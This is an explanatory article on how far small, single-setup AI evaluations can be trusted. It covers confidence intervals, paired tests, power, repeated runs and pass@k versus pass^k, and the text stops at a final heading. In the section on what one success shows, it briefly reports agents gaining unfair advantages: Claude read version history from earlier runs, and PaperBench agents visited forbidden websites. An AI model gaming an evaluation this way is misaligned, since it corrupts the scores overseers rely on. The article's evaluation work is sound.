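# How much small AI model evaluations run on a single setup can show

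## What a small evaluation on one setup measures

In an evaluation, an AI model attempts a set of tasks, and a person or a program scores the attempts. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new version is an improvement, buyers use them to choose between products, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is moving. A task set published for others to reuse is called a benchmark. Some benchmarks contain thousands of questions, but many of the results that people share come from a few dozen tasks that one author ran once on one machine. How much such a result should change a reader's mind depends on what the author claims it shows.

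### How a score comes about

Take a coding task. The evaluator starts with a problem and a criterion of success, for instance a bug in a program and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. Problem and criterion together make one task, and the number of tasks is the sample size, n. Next the evaluator writes a prompt, the instructions that go to the model along with the problem. People do this differently even for very simple evaluations. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects their results, compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how random the model's choice of the next token is, a token being a word or part of a word. At 0 the model always takes the likeliest.)

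The prompt then goes to an inference engine, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, which is the software that loads a trained model and produces its output. At temperatures above 0, the engine makes random choices as it generates text, starting from a number called the seed. People who run a model on a workstation choose the engine and hardware, while those who rent a model over the internet leave both to a provider. Epoch AI found that some providers returned empty answers, some cut answers off before the length they advertised, and some rejected requests when busy. In that comparison, a request that still failed after three retries counted as a wrong answer, so a busy server could lower a model's score on questions the model never received.

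A multiple-choice question needs only one reply, but a coding task usually needs an agent, a model that works in many steps and uses tools to open files, edit them, run commands and look at the results. A harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the program that gives the agent its instructions and tools and passes messages between the model and the computer. Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changes results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the harness and model together as the thing under test.

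The last part of the setup is the grader. For code, it is usually a program that runs the tests. For a multiple-choice question, it is a few lines of code that pick out the chosen letter, and for an essay or a research report, it is often a second language model with a list of criteria. All of these are automated scoring, and all of them can be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' own code. An Anthropic researcher then noticed that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, which made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive harness.

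A run is one attempt by a model at a task, and the transcript is the full record of that run (messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results). The setup is everything around the model that can affect the score: hardware, inference engine, settings, prompt, harness and working environment. The score is the number of passes divided by the number of runs, n, written as a percentage. It describes only one model in one setup, on those tasks and with that grader.

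### An invented example with 20 tasks

Suppose one author gives two models, A and B, the same 20 coding tasks, once each, on one workstation, and grades the results with unit tests. A solves 14 and B solves 11, so the author has a score of 70% and a score of 55%. The two totals hide how far the successes overlap:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| A fails | 2 | 4 | 6 |
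| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

With these 40 runs in hand the author might write any of the following:

1. A can do this kind of task at least once.
2. A succeeds about 70% of the time.
3. A is better than B.
4. A will do as well on other tasks and machines.
5. B cannot do a given task.

In a blog post these tend to run together, often within one paragraph. They need quite different evidence.

One genuine success is enough to show that A can do such a task at all, and the author has 14 candidates. More tasks or more runs would add little. The author can read all 14 transcripts to check whether the grader was right to pass each one, and whether the agent solved the problem or found the answer already available. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left behind by earlier runs. In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark in which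 agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of 646 runs for websites they had put off limits. They found 10 cases and set those scores to zero.

"About 70% of the time" describes a rate usually called pass@1, the probability that a model solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. Each task has its own probability, and a single run per task reveals little about it. A score of 14 out of 20 could come from a model that always solves 14 of the tasks and never solves the other six, or just as well from one with a 70% chance on every task. If a user can retry, the second model will succeed at least once in three attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973), while retrying never helps with the first. Supporting the overall rate requires enough tasks that a few unusual ones can't determine the average, preferably several runs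 of each, and a confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. Showing what the rate means for a particular task requires repeated runs.

The comparison between A and B depends on only seven of the 20 tasks, those where their outcomes differ. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, treats a score as a measurement and "A is better than B" as a decision, and compares the two models' outcomes on the same tasks. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, subtracting B's outcome from A's in the example gives +1 on five tasks, −1 on two and 0 on the remaining 13. The average difference is (5 − 2)/20 = 0.15, a lead of 15 percentage points for A. If A had failed three of the five tasks that only it solved, the models would have tied at 11 passes each.

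Huang also wants the evaluator to decide beforehand how large a lead would justify preferring A, since A can be ahead by one task without being far enough ahead to be worth switching to. Even establishing that A is ahead can take many tasks. Huang replayed finished benchmark records to see what share of the tasks an evaluator must run before the partial result reliably agrees with the full one about which system is ahead, with no more than a quarter of comparisons left undecided. The share was 15% for AppWorld, where agents operate apps, 25% for tau-bench, where they use tools while dealing with a user, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, or 450 of the 500 tasks. These figures concern agreement with the full benchmark result, and Huang makes no claim about tasks outside the benchmark, such as those a reader choosing between A and B would need done.

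The author can predict how A will do on other tasks only if the 20 tasks are a fair sample of some wider kind. Tasks from the author's own work are at best a sample of that work. NIST, the US standards institute, addressed this problem in a February 2026 report, AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population those questions stand for. According to Future Ethics' summary, NIST finds that evaluators conflate the two and often calculate confidence intervals by a method that does not match the quantity they are estimating. NIST proposes a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, and tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. No such method could help the author predict how A will do on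 "other machines", because all 40 runs happened on one workstation and the effect of changing the setup cannot be estimated from them.

The hardest of the five claims to establish is that B cannot do a given task. B failed nine tasks, but it tried each only once, and even if it could solve a task half the time, it would have a 50% chance of failing a single run. A solved five of the nine, so those tasks are possible in this setup. The four that neither model solved may be faulty. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. Its example comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where an audit found that an agent could fail for saving a script in the wrong place, although the instructions didn't say where to save it. A reference solution, meaning a known answer that passes the grader, rules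 out the most serious fault, which is a task that no answer can pass. The author still has to give B many attempts, with other prompts and another harness, because one success would refute the claim and no number of failures quite proves it.

### Five sources of error

The 14 and the 11 can mislead for five separate reasons:

- Choice of tasks: a different 20 might have been easier, or might have suited B.
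- Chance between runs: the same model can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow.
- Setup: another machine, engine, prompt or harness might have given other scores.
- Grading: the tests may pass bad work or fail good work.
- Selection of what gets published: the author might not have posted a duller result, or might have posted the best of several attempts.

Results can still vary randomly between runs when the temperature is set to 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites work by Ouyang and colleagues in which the same request produced different code even when the model always chose the most likely token.

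Published versions of this list vary in length. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), on evaluation across languages, separates the randomness in a model's output from the sampling error in the choice of test questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, adds prompting and scoring choices, and states that its own error bars cover only the choice of questions. It did not vary the prompt, although it cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which, for 15 of 25 benchmark tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts tended to rank the models in opposite orders. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to all five. It lists sampling randomness, differences in protocol and numerical execution, dataset coverage, scoring code, and participants who report only their favourable runs or make up scores.

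The five sources of error need to be kept separate because reducing one does not reduce the others. If the author ran every task ten times, the error from chance between runs would shrink a good deal, but the other four would be unchanged. A standard error bar can also look reassuringly narrow when it covers only one of the five sources.

### Why well-funded organisations also run small evaluations

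PaperBench has 20 tasks, one per paper and as many as the invented example, and adding more would have been slow and expensive. Starace and colleagues wrote a grading rubric for each paper with one of its original authors, which took several weeks per paper. Grading a single attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so they built a language-model judge, which cost about $66 per attempt. A 12-hour run of OpenAI's o1 model on one paper cost about $400, or about $8,000 for all 20. They answer the complaint about size by pointing to the 8,316 separately gradable requirements in the rubrics. Having that many requirements makes each paper's score more precise, but it helps much less in predicting how an agent would do on other papers, because requirements within a paper tend to be met or missed together: a submission without the script that re-runs its experiments gets zero on every requirement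 about running code or matching results. The effective sample size for that prediction is therefore much closer to 20 than to 8,316.

Those are 2025 prices for a 2025 model. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives June 2026 figures of $715 to $935 for one pass of one model through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which is under two dollars a task. A pass through Commit0's 54 tasks cost $64 to $674, depending on the model. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a single run in which an AI worked for 19 days on one task from the institute's MirrorCode benchmark. That run cost $2,600, and few people would repeat it ten times to get an error bar.

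Evaluations can be large when a model writes the tasks. *SecProbe* (2026), on security flaws in code, generates a task for about 64 cents. Running its 353 tasks once with nine models under two harnesses, over 6,000 runs, costs roughly $5,000. Evaluations tend to have fewer tasks when people write them. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on errands on the live web, has 77 human-written tasks, and its best agent passed 42 of them (54.55%). Long tasks are even scarcer. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite, and these long tasks matter most for judging recent models.

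Established evaluators therefore publish results from designs much like the invented author's. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a test of office work with 91 tasks and one run of each. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article, with one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that judging the output by the standards for human staff was more work than running most standard benchmarks. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again tested six models, and none met the standard. This line of work grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one researcher picked three tasks and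 spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it.

A small sample can be enough when the effect is large. Anthropic advises teams building an agent to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent have large effects. Smaller effects need larger samples. When Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and 198 questions were too few to tell whether the difference was real. The author with the workstation is trying to explain a 15-point gap with about a tenth as many tasks.

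## What statistics and simulation say about scores on few tasks

By the 1930s, statisticians had worked out most of the methods needed to interpret a score like 14 out of 20. People who evaluate language models seldom use them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. These methods account for the choice of tasks and for chance variation between runs, although a score from a single run per task combines the two. They can't account for the setup, the grader or the choice of what to publish.

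### Tasks as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that an evaluator drew the questions at random from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. The model has some average score over that whole population, and its score on the test is an estimate of that average. Another draw of 20 tasks would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray from the population average. For pass/fail tasks it depends only on the score p and the number of tasks n:

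standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model A's standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many tasks. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws follow a normal curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. A's textbook 95% confidence interval is therefore 50% to 90%.

Running every task several times reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from chance differences between runs. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. In that case, even unlimited repeats would remove only two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

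The formula assumes a fair sample. If the author chose these 20 tasks because they were easy to write tests for, the formula still gives 10 points, but the interval is centered on the wrong average.

### Intervals that work with 20 tasks

The central limit theorem applies to large samples, and a sample of 20 is not large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations, where the true success rate is known, to check how much this matters. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of pass/fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

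A 95% confidence interval should contain the true score 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the interval based on the normal distribution contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages, also did worse with fewer questions.

The normal interval fails most obviously when a model passes every task or none. In both cases p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. A model that passes 20 out of 20 tasks gets an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies that it would never fail a task. Bowyer and colleagues computed normal intervals for results from a 20-question LangChain benchmark, in which an agent spells out strings by calling a separate tool for each letter. Some of the intervals collapsed to a point, and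 others extended outside the range from 0% to 100%.

These extreme scores cause much of the shortfall in the simulation. Because the simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, every possible score was equally likely. With three questions, scores of 0 and 3 made up half of all results, so the normal interval could be right at most half the time.

The normal approximation works better for middling scores. By direct calculation for 20 tasks, the normal interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time if that rate is 70%, 88% if it is 90%, and only 64% if it is 95%. The approximation therefore causes little error for the author's score of 14 out of 20, but a lot for a strong model on easy tasks.

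The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the collapse. It takes in every candidate true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed score. Solving for the two ends gives the formula that Bowyer and colleagues set out in an appendix, here slightly rearranged, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

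For A, the centre is 66.8% and the half-width is 18.7 points, so the interval runs from 48% to 85%. The centre is closer to 50% than A's observed pass rate is. Adding two passes and two failures to the record would shift the pass rate by about the same amount.

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same interval. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the results came in. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after s passes and f failures the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). For A this is Beta(15, 7), and its middle 95% again runs from 48% to 85%. Statisticians call this a credible interval. Under that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is what people often wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

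| Passes out of 20 | Normal | Wilson | Beta posterior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (model B) | 33–77% | 34–74% | 34–74% | 32–77% |
| 14 (model A) | 50–90% | 48–85% | 48–85% | 46–88% |
| 19 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% | 75–100% |
| 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% | 83–100% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval in the last column covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or one based on the Beta posterior.

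Critics of Bayesian intervals usually object that someone has to choose the prior. Bowyer and colleagues chose a flat prior so that the results would outweigh it, then tested it on simulated models whose true rates were clustered rather than evenly spread. With very few questions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem shrank quickly as they added questions. Arawjo ran separate simulations for samples of 15 to 100 items and also chose the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail score. He strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items, and his software reports no statistics below 15, a minimum the invented evaluation barely meets.

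Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title, *Don't Use the CLT*, suggests. Miller's formulas assume many questions, and he thinks new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval at that size. They decline to name a sample size at which the interval becomes safe, because that depends on the case and the alternatives are just as easy to calculate.

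### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A's interval of 48% to 85% overlaps B's of 34% to 74%, but overlap alone doesn't mean that the evaluation found no difference. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for scoring models, recommends declaring a difference only when intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious, but when both models attempted the same tasks, it ignores which tasks each one solved. Suppose B had solved only seven tasks, all of them among A's 14. The intervals would still overlap, at 48% to 85% for A and 18% to 57% for B. Yet A would have solved all seven tasks on which the models differed, and a split that one-sided has a probability of 1 in 64 between equally good models.

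Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the task-by-task differences. This reduces the standard error more when the same tasks are hard for both models, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect of the shared difficulty. In the invented example, the standard error of A's lead falls only from 15 points to 13, because A's and B's scores were just moderately correlated.

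Counting wins across benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Miller imagines two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, with Dreadnought ahead on two of three well-known benchmarks. Its lead of 3.1 points on HumanEval's 164 questions has a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 points ahead to 1.0 behind. Its lead on the multilingual test MGSM is just as uncertain. Only Galleon's lead of 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, has an interval that excludes zero.

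For pass/fail results, an exact test avoids assuming a bell curve. A and B had different outcomes on seven tasks, and A won five. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be a fair coin toss. The chance of five or more heads in seven tosses is 29/128, and including splits that favour B just as strongly doubles it to 0.45. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no real difference. Arawjo prefers a less conservative variant, the mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 0.29 here. With seven disagreements, one model would have had to win all seven for either version to fall below the customary threshold of 0.05.

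A p-value of 0.45 does not show that the models are equal. The interval for the true difference between them runs from 12 points in B's favour to 40 points in A's. It comes from Bonett and Price's method, which adds one imaginary win to each side before calculating and did best for paired pass/fail results in Arawjo's simulations.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results, but Arawjo disputes the choice. Every non-Bayesian method they tried performed badly with few questions, but they did not try Bonett and Price's. Arawjo compared that method with the Bayesian one and found that Bonett and Price's had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. Some of Arawjo's criticism doesn't apply to an evaluation of this size, because the Bayesian method gets worse only beyond about 125 items.

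With the two Beta posteriors, and ignoring the pairing, the Bayesian approach gives a probability of about 83% that A's true rate is higher than B's, a number readers can use directly. This sounds far more encouraging than a p-value of 0.45, but it assumes that A and B were equally likely to be better before the data, and it counts any lead, however small. The probability that A leads by at least ten points is only about 60%, which is probably the more useful number if switching from B to A costs money.

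### How many tasks a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually plan for 80%. To find a true difference δ with that power, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the number of tasks has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single task. If each model attempts its own set of tasks, and their true rates are 70% and 55%, V is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.4575. The author needs about 160 tasks per model. If both models attempt the same tasks and disagree on 35% of them, as A and B did, V falls to 0.3275 and about 115 tasks are enough. Run the other way, the formula shows that 20 shared tasks can reliably detect only a lead of roughly 36 points.

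Using too few tasks also distorts significant results. On 20 tasks, the smallest lead with p below 0.05 in the exact test is six wins to none, or 30 points. If A's true advantage is 15 points, every significant result in its favour will overstate it at least twofold. The exaggeration gets worse if authors publish only their significant results.

Differences between leading models are often smaller than 15 points, and because the formula divides by δ squared, smaller differences require many more questions. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, so he advises writing at least 1,000. That number is optimistic for most evaluations because it assumes the evaluator can measure the model's chance of success on each question exactly, without randomness in the answers. With one run per question and the plausible amount of randomness Miller gives elsewhere in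 the paper, the requirement rises to nearly 3,900.

Miller also considers an evaluation with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both are larger than the six-point spread that Epoch AI saw when it varied prompts and temperatures on that benchmark.

### What zero successes leave open

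Suppose B had failed all 20 tasks. If its true success rate were r, the probability of 20 failures would be (1 − r)²⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 13.9%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on B's success rate would therefore be about 14%, or one task in seven. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of tasks, gives 15%.

Ruling out low success rates takes many more tasks. An evaluation with no successes needs 59 tasks to get the upper bound on the success rate below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%. By the same arithmetic, a score of 20 out of 20 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, which matters if one failure in ten would be a serious problem.

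The bound applies to the average success rate over a population of tasks. B might fail most of them every time but reliably solve one kind that happened not to be among the 20. For a single task, one failed attempt is consistent with a success rate of up to 95%, and ten failed attempts lower that limit to 26%.

### How far 14 out of 20 should move a reader

Intervals give the range of true rates compatible with the results. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the results favour one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The chance of exactly 14 passes in 20 is 19.2% if A's true rate is 70% and 3.7% if it is 50%, so the ratio is about 5 to 1 in favour of 70%.

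The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so readers who started with different beliefs should draw different conclusions from the same result. Someone who thought true rates of 50% and 70% equally likely should now see an 84% probability that the true rate is 70%. For someone who had good reason to think 50% four times as likely as 70%, perhaps from a larger benchmark, that probability is 56%. The result is therefore modest evidence for 70% over 50%. It hardly favors 70% over 60%, because that likelihood ratio is only 1.5 to 1.

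The comparison between A and B provides even less evidence. The seven disagreements are only 1.9 times as likely under the hypothesis that fits them best, that A wins five in every seven, as under the hypothesis that the models are equal. Even that ratio is inflated, because the best-fitting hypothesis was chosen after seeing the result.

Likelihood ratios multiply over independent tasks, so they grow fast. A score of 140 out of 200 would favour 70% over 50% by about 14 million to 1. That figure can't be taken at face value, because the calculation leaves out the possibility of a faulty grader or an odd selection of tasks. Well before the ratio reaches the millions, these become a more likely source of error than chance.

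### Related tasks and hierarchical models

All these calculations treat the tasks as independent. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, or translate one question into several languages, and a model that misunderstands the text tends to get all the questions about it wrong. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds to the usual variance a measure of how much results within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 questions, each in ten languages, it was almost twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction was only 10%, so the number of groups alone is not enough to predict the size of the correction.

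Coding tasks come in groups too. Suppose the 20 tasks came from four codebases, five from each, and results within a codebase had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average score would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as with independent tasks, so the 20 tasks would carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups to be reliable. In simulations with five questions per group, Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered normal interval missed its target coverage when the sample was small. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

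In a simple hierarchical model, each group of tasks has its own success rate, and these rates are drawn from a common distribution. Results from one group then inform the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an AI model passed all five tasks from one codebase and 70% of the tasks across all codebases. Its estimated success rate on that one codebase is 100% if we use only those five tasks, and 70% if we ignore which codebase each task came from. With the overall rate held at 70%, the hierarchical model's estimate is (5 + 0.7d)/(5 + d), where d is larger when the codebases are more alike. The estimate is 85% if d is 5 and 76% if d is 20.

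The UK AI Security Institute has built a general version. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework for fitting such models to evaluations with several layers, such as repeated runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and subject areas within a benchmark. The institute's summary, UK AISI's *HiBayES*, gives cost as one motive, since an agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens to solve a single task. It describes three applications:

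- For one model on several benchmarks of different sizes, the framework handled the uneven numbers without discarding or padding data.
- For two models across many subject areas, it found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests, with a fuller account of the uncertainty.
- For four models on GAIA, an agent benchmark, it coped with tasks that models solved either always or never, where simpler methods struggle.

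The institute concludes that evaluators can manage with less data, but its applications support this only in part. Real data can show that a hierarchical model fits well, but not that its intervals contain the truth as often as they should, because nobody knows the AI models' true abilities on those benchmarks. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares methods as the amount of data varies. Its hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an AI model were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

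Partial pooling requires stronger assumptions, including that the groups are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. If A really is perfect on one codebase because its developers trained it on that code, partial pooling will pull a correct estimate down. The evaluator also has to estimate d from the results, and four codebases contain little information about it, so the amount of pooling will depend largely on the prior. With 20 tasks, the author could fit such a model, but much of the added precision would come from the assumptions.

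Evaluators can check the assumption that tasks are similar when they have more data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, had only five tasks but many participants. The researchers fitted models with and without pooling across the tasks, tested how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to, and kept a pooled model.

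Larger collections of results also let researchers ask more detailed questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a hierarchical statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. It includes a term for how well each AI model suits a given harness on a given benchmark. This fit can change a ranking even when the models' average abilities stay the same. Someone who tests with only one harness cannot separate its effect from ability.

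### Official guidance in 2026

Government bodies began to publish advice on these matters this year, but little of it is for someone with 20 tasks. In January, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyze and report the results. Arawjo notes that NIST and Canada's AI safety institute now ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals, but that such guidance often doesn't specify a method, and that specific recommendations tend to assume a large benchmark.

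In July 2026 NAAIMES, a network of ten governments' evaluation bodies, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network advises evaluators to use power analysis to assess the number of test items, and to balance power against cost. The document does not cover interpreting results or evaluating agents. The network considers it an open research question whether cheaper, cut-down versions of evaluations are good practice.

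NIST's AI 800-3, published in February, covers the statistics in the most detail. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions. According to NIST's announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the simple standard error is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed benchmark, because its questions are then treated as fixed, not randomly drawn. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. An author can therefore be right that model A beat model B on 20 tasks without having good evidence that A would win on another 20.

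The regression that NIST recommends is related to HiBayES, and NIST reports that it likewise gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. With repeated runs, it can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. They were fairly consistent on any one table problem but varied more from problem to problem, while their answers to the same question about an argument were less stable.

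## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation

The most direct way to measure how much chance affects a score is to repeat the evaluation. If the model, tasks and setup stay the same, any change in the score between runs is due to chance.

### Ten full runs of 500 coding tasks

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, three researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, tested three open models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developer recommends. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

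The researchers ran each configuration in full ten times without changing anything, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The model DeepSWE-preview, in a simple harness called nano-agent, averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The standard deviation, which measures how far a single full run typically strays from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. If a new model beats an old one by two points after one full run each, it may therefore be no better.

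Scores vary more between runs when an evaluation has fewer tasks, because there are fewer results to average out chance. If results on individual tasks were equally unstable, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become 7.5 points on 20. Across ten full runs of the 20 tasks, the highest and lowest scores would then typically differ by more than 20 points, or four to five tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six model-harness pairs. It was larger in four, although ten full runs are too few to show that the increases were real. Scores can still vary at temperature 0 because inference engines can round numbers differently from run to run, which is enough to change which token is most likely. The lower temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other harness,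 R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. An author who picks temperature 0 to make a result reproducible may therefore report a score that still varies and that describes a setting people would not use in practice.

Devstral-2's score depended far more on the harness than on random variation between runs. It averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and the ten scores in each harness were close together.

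### How one token changes the outcome

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Once two runs differ by a single token, the probabilities of every later token differ as well. In an agent's run, the tool calls soon differ too. The tools then return different results, which become part of the text the model continues from.

In the KTH experiment, the first difference between repeated runs usually came within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 delayed the first difference from a median of token 5 to token 56, but did not prevent it.

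One example task was to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop directly over the pages it makes from long lists. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and put the method in the right place, and only its solution passed the tests.

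This pair shows how a small difference can grow. But almost all pairs of runs diverged early, and the agents still solved some tasks every time, so most early differences probably matter less. The researchers expect results to vary more on longer tasks, where a difference has more steps to grow, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

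Repeated runs allow two measures that a single run cannot provide. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent solved a task in c out of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Take a task that an agent solved in six of ten runs. Any five of those runs include at least one success, because only four failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Only six of the 252 possible sets of five contain nothing but successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 2.4%.

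Averaged over all 500 tasks, the KTH results for two of the agents were:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test every attempt and keep one that works. Someone who wants to leave the agent unattended needs it to succeed every time, so the relevant measure is pass^k. The first agent's pass@k is 53%, and its pass^k is 16%.

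The same figures show how an agent's successes are spread over the tasks. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its average success rate, pass@5 and pass^5 would all be 34.4%. The actual results lie between these extremes. The agent solves some tasks nearly every time, fails many nearly every time, and is unreliable on a large group of others. The best guess is that model A's 14 out of 20 reflects a similar mixture.

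Newer models also gain from retries on long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 106 jobs in business software, most of which took over 100 steps. For four of the models, the best of three attempts scored about eight points higher than a single attempt. Those scores include partial credit, and even the strongest model completed fewer than 4% of the jobs in full.

### Thirty mathematics problems and 20 seeds

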